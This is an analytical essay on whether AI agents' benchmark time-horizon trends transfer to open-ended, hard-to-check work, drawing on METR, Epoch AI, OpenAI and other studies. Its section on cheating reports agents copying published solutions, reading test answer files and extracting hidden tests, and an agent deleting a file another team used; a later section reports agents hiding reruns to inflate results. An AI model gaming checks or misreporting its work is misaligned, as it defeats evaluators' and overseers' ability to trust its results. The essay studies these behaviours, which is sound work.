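Maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). METR calls this weak evidence. Among only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference is 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap widened in two of the three projects and seemed to narrow in the third. The time horizons are no more conclusive, because the doubling time based on maintainers' verdicts could be anywhere from two months shorter to 158 months longer than the one based on tests.

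Even if acceptance really rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, the acceptable share of passing work need not have fallen. METR's counts of passing patches imply that test scores averaged 56% and rose by about 28 points a year. Adjusted acceptance averaged 24 points less, or 57% of the test score. If that share had stayed constant, acceptance would have risen by 16 points a year, 12 fewer than test scores, which is slightly more than the 9.6-point difference METR measured.

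The study is therefore compatible with a constant share, as in the second row of the worked example, where score and acceptable output grow in proportion. If the share was constant, and also the same for short and long tasks, the trend would carry over even though the level doesn't. METR can't tell whether the share was the same for short and long tasks, because the study covered only five models and mostly short tasks.

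### Passing by cheating

An agent can also engage in reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In METR's 2025 study, for example, the agent several times found the human author's solution online, and METR excluded those runs. A badly documented patch still does part of the job, but a copied patch doesn't show that the agent could have written it.

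Cheating can greatly inflate scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, which fell to 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were not counted. Agents looked up published solutions or read the answer from the files that ran the test. Some models' scores were up to five times too high, while one model never cheated, so the raw scores were a poor guide to which models were better. Stern instructions against cheating reduced its overall frequency from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given them.

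Current models also differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high end, with rates of 50.9% and 62.8%. The margins of error are large. For example, the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, but it could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

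Gray Swan's 62.8% cheating rate doesn't mean that 62.8% of a model's benchmark passes are false, because its scenarios differ from METR's tasks and its definition of cheating includes overstepping boundaries. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

METR tries to exclude cheating from its time-horizon estimates. It flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review these runs and settle the scores. By default, it counts a cheating attempt as a failure. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it also changed or dropped some tasks because they were easy to cheat on.

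The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how cheating attempts were counted. On one task, the model tried to reveal hidden tests through its intermediate submissions, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) put its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The second figure is at least 24 times the first, which is about 4.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the current rate.

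The first figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The second is too high if the model would have failed any of them. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids both errors but removes the data for several of the longest tasks. R&D World reports that this method gave a figure of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

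Cheating can distort the trend in horizons as well as their level. Under METR's rule, a developer that trains its next model to cheat less could lengthen the measured horizon without making the model more capable, because some former failures would become honest successes. Anthropic's models may have changed in this way, since Faisal gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for the later Opus 5.5. Undetected cheating, by contrast, makes horizons too long. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and NIST, the US standards agency, both warn that their searches for cheating may miss cases. Efroni's remedy is to plant known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

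### Whether the rejected work was nearly good enough

METR cautions that the reviewers were judging first drafts, and that many of the faults they found are easy to repair once someone points them out. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch ready to merge, a third of the average time for the whole job. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by METR staff, but they suggest that a draft no maintainer would merge can still save time, if reading it doesn't take too long.

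Small repairs explain only part of the gap. The maintainers in the 2026 study also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. METR recalculated the scores with a lower threshold, counting any test-passing patch that was more than about 80% of the way there. Around 85% of the human patches met this threshold. The unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers fell from 35 points to 24, so roughly a third of it came from near misses. Most of the rest came from patches that the maintainers thought needed more work.

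The agents' instructions covered some of the reviewers' standards. In the 2025 study, the instructions told the agent to run the project's own formatting checks, but three of the four passing patches still had formatting or typing errors. The instructions did not ask for documentation that met the project's standards. In the 2026 study, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because the agents were not told to write any.

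METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. If so, the gap in level is partly due to the test conditions. A further study could give the agents a written guide to each project's standards and one round of comments, then count how many patches still fall short. Any remaining failures would suggest that maintainers apply standards they can recognise but can't easily write down, which are closer to what makes open-ended work hard to check.

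The reply may also weaken as tasks get longer. In its January 2026 post, METR warns that although an agent with twice the time horizon may need half as many human interventions, its failures will probably be more complex and take more work to fix. Correcting a poor design decision made early in a month-long project could mean redoing most of the project, whereas adding a missing page of documentation takes minutes.

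The two studies are good evidence that, for models up to September 2025, the third assumption fails for the level of ability, at least in mature open-source projects. They don't show whether it also fails for the rate of improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model whose code the maintainers reviewed, is more than a year older than the models behind the 27-hour horizon. At the current rate, the horizon doubles about four times over that gap. Code quality may have kept improving since Sonnet 4.5, and METR adds that maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code.

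## Open-ended tasks that only people can judge

Every patch that METR's maintainers reviewed came from a benchmark with automatic tests. Much open-ended work has no such tests, so only people can score it. Several groups have now given agents such work. Their results bear mainly on overlap, the first of the four assumptions, because they provide success rates for tasks that METR's benchmark leaves out.

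### Designing evaluations and grading philosophy

In November 2026, METR published results on tasks that rely on judgment alongside the 27-hour horizon. In one task, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, which METR's researchers rate. In another, it scores philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But according to Newsroom America, models scored the arguments less well than people did, and METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

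METR's wording is more positive than that zero. It describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The zero and this description can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness to METR's staff, or if the staff did not count borderline designs as useful.

Counting useful designs can also hide a trend. Suppose staff rate designs from 0 to 10 and call a design useful if it scores at least 7. If every design scores close to the average, and the average rises from 2 to 6 in a year, the count stays at zero. It would jump once the average passed 7. METR's graded wording records an improvement, but "borderline" and "clearly" have no units, so nobody can turn the change into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR study, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult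 to establish.

The staff's ratings are a proxy for how useful an evaluation will be. Researchers learn its actual usefulness by running it on several generations of models, and a design that looks clever when proposed may prove too easy within months. The ratings therefore show how agents compare with METR's standards today, and they suggest in which direction that is changing.

### Two unpublished research questions

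For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked researchers who had written that paper to grade the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model for tables has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the AI model, and access to the open web and to graphics processors for experiments.

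Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. The agents did all the engineering without help, though, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Of 11 collaborators who predicted the outcome, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

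Two rejections are weak evidence that the time horizon measured on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to open-ended work, because METR's curve also predicts failure on projects this long. Suppose each original paper took 500 hours. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.7 would succeed on a task of that length about 11% of the time, so it would fail both tasks nearly four times in five. An agent with a shorter horizon would fail even more often.

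Both agents dropped ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent failed because it ran out of money or got lost in a long chain of steps, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. In the terms of the transport formula, the feature that mattered seems to have been the need to decide when a question is settled, a decision that a program usually makes on a checkable task.

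The agents also sent drafts to other AI systems for review. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. Its final reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. When one external reviewing tool gave a more favorable verdict than the others, both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

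The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The AI reviews are a partial check on this bias, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Conference reviewing is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. At that rate, two papers good enough to be accepted once could both be rejected by a second committee about one time in four. Bad luck is still a poor explanation for these rejections, because the scores were so low and the graders were confident in them.

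Submitting AI-written papers to conferences without revealing their origin would avoid the graders' bias, but it makes it easy for developers to announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the agent software caused the failures. Both models are from mid-2026, so the study provides evidence about their level of ability but not about how fast ability is improving.

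### Invention with a measurable score

An agent may fail with human graders because it lacks ability or because it doesn't share their taste. Researchers can separate the two by asking for an invention whose benefit a program can measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training, and compared the results with a recent human invention that the agents had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

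Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, but its method made training much slower. After equal training time, the figure was 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

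Both agents overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. If the scores of such runs vary at random around the same average, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments in the shadow evaluations, and the agents there tended to give up attractive claims in favour of negative results.

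A program measured the gain, so disagreement about what counts as good research can't explain the shortfall. Some of the difficulty of research would therefore remain even with a perfect automatic judge of papers. It also follows that "checkable" covers very different tasks. Speeding up a program and inventing a training method are both scored with a number, but an agent can often speed up a program by combining techniques it already knows.

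Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it gave agents a training task with a measurable target and no internet access. Models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

In Epoch AI's test, models struggled to carry out a known idea as well as to invent a new one. Newer models had probably seen the human method in training, but they still failed to match its full gain. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments gave negative results.

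The human result is a demanding comparison because Epoch AI chose a published success. Other researchers may have used as much computing time on ideas that failed, and such results are rarely published. A fairer test of the agents' current ability would give several researchers the same baseline, computing budget and deadline as the agents. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago, but results from one task and one generation of uncontaminated models aren't enough to measure how fast models are improving.

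### Freelance projects and office work

Studies of paid work use many more tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 completed freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built from their own work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) der ​ives more than 6,000 text tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves, and collects over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers.

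| Study | Typical task length | What the judges asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 11.5 hours (median) | Would a reasonable client accept this as at least equal to the freelancer's work? | 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 7 hours (average) | Is this better than, equal to or worse than a professional's version? | About 13% better or equal for GPT-4o, 40% for GPT-5 and just under half for the best model |
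| Mertens and colleagues | 1.5 hours (for the result shown) | Is the quality at least minimally sufficient? | About 60% in spring 2024, above 70% in summer 2025 |

Task selection probably explains much of the difference between 2.5% and 70%. Mertens and colleagues included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly address. GDPval's tasks end in digital files such as reports and spreadsheets, and the instructions supply much of the background. Freelance projects often involve video, sound or 3D models, which agents handled poorly. The standards also differ, since "minimally sufficient" is easier to meet than "as good as what the client paid for".

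The freelance projects suggest that time horizons are much shorter on open-ended work than on METR's tasks. GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes was among the longest METR had measured by October 2025. A METR curve of typical steepness would give it a 24% chance on an 11.5-hour task, but the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. With the same steepness, a 2.5% success rate at that task length corresponds to a horizon of about four minutes. This estimate is rough because the projects varied greatly in length and the curve is least reliable at very low success rates.

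GDPval gives a different impression. For GPT-5 on a seven-hour task, the time-horizon curve predicts a 31% success rate, while GDPval's judges rated the model's work as at least equal to the professional's about 40% of the time. These numbers measure different things. A second professional of equal skill would match or beat the first only somewhat more than half the time, so 40% is closer to human performance than it sounds. The ratings also don't show whether the work is usable, since work that loses the comparison may be good enough and work that wins may contain a serious mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better when the task included more context, which suggests that scores would fall in offices where much of the context is unwritten.

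Two of the studies give a rate of improvement, and they cover nearly the same 15 months. Patwardhan and colleagues describe progress on GDPval as roughly linear. OpenAI's score rose by about 27 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, or just under two points a month. A score with a maximum of 100% can't keep rising in a straight line, so log-odds are more useful for comparing it with time horizons. With METR's typical steepness of 0.7, the rise equals about three doublings of the horizon, or one every five months.

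Mertens and colleagues measured a rise in success rate from 60% to 70%, which is equivalent to only 0.9 doublings on the same curve, or one doubling every 16 months. METR's benchmark horizon doubled four to five times in that period. If horizons on the workers' tasks had grown that fast and the curve had stayed equally steep, the success rate would have risen from 60% to about 93%.

This looks like strong evidence that the trend doesn't carry over, but its strength depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If success falls steeply with length and growth is fast, agents go from failing to succeeding on a narrow set of tasks within a short time, a pattern Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. They found little sign of this. Instead, performance rose like a tide, gradually and across many tasks at once, as it would if length made little difference to success.

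On a very flat curve, a small gain in success rate can mean a large gain in horizon. The 10-point rise would equal four or five doublings only if a model that succeeds on 70% of 1.5-hour tasks also succeeded on about 63% of 15-hour tasks. If the curve were as steep as METR's, the model would succeed on 32%. On the flatter curve, the horizon would be hundreds of hours and a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

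The success rate is a more direct basis for a forecast. Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, if recent trends continue. Extending the log-odds trend in a straight line gives about 92% at the start of 2030. These forecasts apply to work that resembles the tasks in the study, and they don't show when a model could run a freelance project from the first request to the final files.

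### Forecasting as a contrast

Questions about future events are slow to judge, but everyone can eventually see the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. Typical questions include how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether a company will file to go public by a certain date.

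In spring 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 their lead had nearly vanished. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a lead of 20 points means giving the actual outcome about 1.22 times as much probability, for example 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points means 50.13% instead of 50%.

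Other comparisons also show bots catching up with the best people, though unevenly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports bots' results in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. Among forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, one bot came 37th of 51 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 that autumn, and another came 33rd of 54 in spring 2026. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, which extrapolating from the first three contests would not have predicted.

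ForecastBench compares the accuracy of models' forecasts with that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In October 2025, the best model had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By 2026, models had probably matched the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

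These results suggest that slow feedback alone doesn't prevent fast progress. A forecasting question can take a long time to resolve, but it is precisely worded and has one correct answer, so it is easy to judge once the outcome is known. Developers can also get a score within minutes by testing a system on questions that have already been resolved, as long as the answers came out after the model's training data ends. No similar set of answers exists for research directions, because nobody knows what would have happened if a laboratory had chosen a different one.

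The trend in the Metaculus series can't be converted into a doubling time because it measures the gap between bot and human performance, not task length. Part of the gain came from the bots' builders, who learned, for example, to combine several forecasts and to review a bot's past reasoning by hand. A firm would benefit from such improvements too, but a forecast based on models alone would leave them out.

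### Why these tests are hard to repeat

A research question stops being a fair test once models have been trained on its answer. The paper on personas has since been published, so a future model's training data may include it. Epoch AI's test had this problem within months, when new models came out that had already learned the method. METR can keep a programming task private and reuse it for years, but a shadow evaluation needs a new paper for each generation of models, so a difference in scores may come from the papers instead of the models.

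Researchers could get around this by running older models on each new question alongside the latest ones. The older models wouldn't know the answer either, and the same judges could grade all the papers without knowing which model wrote each one. Even then, the study would need to be much larger than any so far. If the share of acceptable papers rose from 10% to 30% between two models, researchers would need about 60 papers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level. At the $3,000 per run that Kirgis and colleagues budgeted for model use, those 120 runs would cost up to $360,000, plus computing time for experiments and days of expert reading for every paper.

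Studies with more tasks can have the same problem when success is rare. A 2.5% success rate on 240 freelance projects means six successes, and the true rate could be between about 1% and 5%. If a new agent completed 12 projects, luck could account for much of the improvement. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had judges compare different agents' work. These comparisons showed steady progress among results that no client would accept.

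Disagreement among judges can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose workers reject one result in five regardless of its quality, because instructions are ambiguous or tastes differ. The highest possible score is then 80%, and the rise from 60% to 70% in the study by Mertens and colleagues becomes a rise from 75% to 87.5% of that maximum. With METR's steepness, the implied doubling time falls from 16 months to about nine. The 16-month figure is not a measurement of how fast agents improve at office work, but progress would still be slower than on METR's benchmark after allowing for this much disagreement.

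Judges may also raise their standards as they see better work. Researchers can detect this by mixing old results into each new batch and checking whether the old results get lower grades than before. An automatic grader would apply the same standard every year at little cost. Patwardhan and colleagues built one for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two experts. But they have made the grader public, and developers can train models to score well on any grader they can run. Its scores could then rise faster than the quality experts see.

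## Success rates on tasks that staff hand to agents

Tests such as the shadow evaluations are expensive and soon go out of date. AI companies have a cheaper source of evidence in the records of new tasks that their own staff give agents every day. These tasks are real work, with missing documentation and changing priorities. But staff don't choose them to measure agents, so the success rate depends on what they delegate as well as on what agents can do.

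### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI published two reports in 2026 on how its researchers use agents. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September), describes the method. OpenAI took records from most of the coding agents its research staff use, including staff who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

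The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier can't determine the outcome of 30% of tasks and labels 46% of the rest successful, the success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The excluded tasks are probably the more open-ended ones, since a finished bug fix leaves clearer evidence than advice about an experiment. Such success rates are therefore better evidence about the checkable part of real work than about the rest.

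The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

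These figures exclude the many tasks on which agents succeeded with a little help. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, agents would have succeeded, with or without help, on more than 70% of such tasks, twice the unaided rate. A manager deciding what to delegate might care more about the higher figure, but the unaided rate is the right one to compare with METR's benchmark, where nobody helps the agent.

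OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A logistic curve through the two October figures gives a 17% chance of unaided success on a 24-hour task, or three days' work. An agent with that success rate can sometimes complete such tasks, but few people would rely on it.

### Which work the average covers

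Success varied widely by task type. EconoTimes reports that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

Checkability alone doesn't explain this spread. A program can test whether serving code returns the right output and how fast, yet agents failed at serving-code tasks three times in four. Such code may have to meet many requirements at once, while someone watching a training run mostly looks for familiar warning signs.

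A change in the mix of tasks could therefore raise the average success rate without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI found that monitoring made up a growing part of agent use between January and August. If the share of monitoring tasks in the two-to-four-hour band rose by 15 percentage points and the share of serving-code tasks fell by the same amount, the band's success rate would rise by about eight points, roughly a third of the increase from 23% to 46%.

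The most open-ended work hardly appears in the records. In September, OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report still criticised agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a 90% success rate on delegated tasks would therefore be weak evidence of how well agents choose research directions. The overlap assumption fails for this kind of work.

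### What Google and Anthropic report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that agents are automating some components of the company's AI research while people remain involved, and that the research as a whole has not sped up significantly. Ramez Naam's comparison, discussed below, includes Google's internal success rates.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that its AI model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people, and partly relies on Claude's own ratings.

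Anthropic's figure is a share of all work, while OpenAI's is a share of delegated work. Suppose a team has 100 hours of work and delegates 20 to an agent, which completes half. A year later the team delegates 60 of its 100 hours, and the agent again completes half. The success rate is 50% both times, but the agent's share of the team's work has risen from 10% to 30%. Anthropic's measure has the advantage that a team can't raise it much by delegating only a few easy tasks. But it also rises when staff become more willing to delegate, so an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months can't be converted into a doubling time.

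### Naam's comparison

Naam bases his case against the time-horizon trend on OpenAI's and Google's success rates. He compares them with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated for the models in each company's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. When Naam instead uses the leading edge of the whole field on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

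Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Multiplying these horizons by the smaller ratios, 33 and 41, implies horizons between six and seven hours for the matched models.

METR measured none of the long horizons in this comparison. Naam's 26.7-hour estimate for the whole field is for 80% success, while METR's 27-hour record is for 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, METR's record corresponds to an 80% horizon of between 4.5 and 6.8 hours. Naam's matched estimates are near the top of that range, but the whole-field estimate is four to six times higher than METR's results suggest. Replacing it with METR's record, converted to 80% success, would reduce the ratio from 133 to between 22 and 34.

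In an addendum, Naam replies to three objections: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

The objection to the index is a strong reason to doubt the exact ratios. Converting an index score into a horizon relies on a relationship fitted to models that have both, and that relationship must also hold for newer models. If it is off by two doublings, the result is wrong by a factor of four. However, a better conversion wouldn't close the gap, because the ratio is still more than 20 based on METR's own record.

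If Anthropic is ahead, its lead could explain why the ratio rises from 33 to 133 when Naam switches from matched models to the whole field. The fourfold difference is two doublings, or about seven months of progress at METR's current rate. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so outsiders can't check whether its staff get better results. But a lead can't explain the ratio of 33, because that compares OpenAI's internal results with an estimate for OpenAI's own model.

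Impossible tasks could matter much more. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a bug that has disappeared, or to find an improvement that doesn't exist. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours on feasible tasks and a steepness of 0.7, which gives it an 80% horizon of 83 minutes. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, it must succeed on 94% of the feasible ones to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to 11 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls proportionally much less, from ten hours to six. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

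METR's benchmark probably contains few impossible tasks, since people have completed many of its tasks. How far to correct the company data for impossible tasks depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how often a request will produce a result should count them, because they are part of the job. For a comparison of ability, the best standard would be how often skilled people succeed at the same requests, which none of the three companies' measures includes.

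### The gap at other success levels

A simpler comparison is between 50% horizons. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon was about three hours at most. The longest METR has measured is 27 hours, which is nine times as long, or 3.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, delegated research work is about 11 months behind the benchmark.

Fitting a logistic curve to OpenAI's two October figures gives a more exact estimate. With each band placed at its midpoint on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the curve has a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and a steepness of 0.66. For the benchmark, the table below uses METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours. The benchmark's 80% horizon, a fifth as long, and its 20% horizon, five times as long, are assumptions in line with the 2025 data.

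| Success level | METR's benchmark | Delegated tasks at OpenAI | Gap | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 16 minutes | 20-fold | 15 months |
| 50% | 27 hours | 2.2 hours | 12-fold | 13 months |
| 20% | 135 hours | 18 hours | 7-fold | 10 months |

The gap widens at higher success rates because success falls more gradually with task length on the delegated tasks, so raising the success rate by a given amount requires much shorter tasks. Success would fall gradually if many failures had little to do with length, such as those caused by impossible requests or missing permissions. Naam's choice of 80% makes the gap look larger than 50% would, although 80% may be closer to what an employer needs before letting an agent work unsupervised.

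The chosen success rate can change which model has the longest time horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for summer 2025 models. Before GPT-5 came out, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon.

GPT-5's results are another check on the delay. On METR's tasks, it had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In October 2026, some 14 months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 13 minutes on delegated tasks and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. At the 50% level, agents therefore did about as well on OpenAI's internal tasks as the best public model had done on METR's benchmark a little over a year earlier. That is a large difference, but much less dramatic than a ratio of 133 suggests.

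### Whose hours OpenAI counts

A difference in how the two organisations count hours could explain the whole gap. METR counts the hours a newcomer takes, whereas OpenAI may be estimating the time for a colleague who already knows the code. If so, and if newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own software repairs, a three-hour task at OpenAI would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, a range that includes METR's 27 hours.

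If the estimates already reflect how long a newcomer would take, they need no correction and the gap remains ninefold. OpenAI could check this by having both a team member and a new hire do a few dozen of the delegated tasks and comparing their times with the estimates.

Even if the estimated times are right on average, random errors in them also make success seem to depend less on task length than it does, because some short tasks end up in the long bands and some long tasks in the short ones. Suppose the true lengths have a standard deviation of two doublings and the estimates add an independent error of one doubling. The measured steepness would then be about a fifth too low, at 0.56 instead of 0.7, and the 80% horizon would appear to be a twelfth of the 50% horizon instead of a seventh. This makes comparisons at 80% less reliable than those at 50%.

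The benchmark results may have the same weakness, since METR also had to estimate the times for most of the longest tasks in its January suite.

### Whether the gap is widening

Naam also writes that, at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated benchmark horizon. If this continued, the benchmark trend would not carry over.

OpenAI's figures for March and October support this at 80% but not at every success level. Fitting one curve to each month's two figures gives the following horizons:

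| Success level | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours | 3 months |

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the benchmark horizon grows almost fourfold in seven months. In that time, the gap would have tripled at 80% success, widened by about half at 50% and narrowed at 20%. Agents seem to have improved more on long tasks that they used to fail almost every time than on short ones they already completed fairly reliably.

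But two data points per month are too few to establish any of these rates. If agents had succeeded on 15% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in March instead of 13%, the 50% horizon that month would have been 35 minutes, and its doubling time would be 3.6 months, the same as METR's. The same two-percentage-point change would cut March's 80% horizon from 13 minutes to under six, and that horizon would have nearly tripled by October. Classifier errors or changes in what staff delegate could easily shift the success rate by that much. OpenAI cites changes in delegation as a reason not to treat the increase as a pure measure of capability.

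### How delegation hides or exaggerates progress

People tend to hand over the tasks they expect an agent to finish, which makes the success rate higher than it would be on all their work. As agents improve, the same people hand over harder tasks, which pulls the rate back down. Suppose a team's three-hour tasks are one third easy, one third medium and one third hard:

| Three-hour tasks | Agent's success in March | Agent's success in October |
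|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 80% |
| Medium | 20% | 50% |
| Hard | 5% | 20% |
| All three in equal numbers | 25% | 50% |

A team that delegates only easy tasks in March and all its tasks in October could record a 50% success rate in both months, even if the agent has improved at every kind of task and its success rate across all the team's work has doubled from 25% to 50%. The October record would be correct, but the March record would overstate the agent's success rate across all the work by a factor of two.

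Staff can distort the trend in the other direction by learning what agents are good at. If the team had delegated everything in March and only easy tasks in October, its success rate would have risen from 25% to 80%, far more than the agent improved. As The Rundown AI notes, better choices about what to delegate could explain part of OpenAI's increase. Staff also get better at giving instructions, which raises success rates even if the model stays the same. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.6% of the Codex users it studied use "skills", which are saved, shareable instructions for complex workflows.

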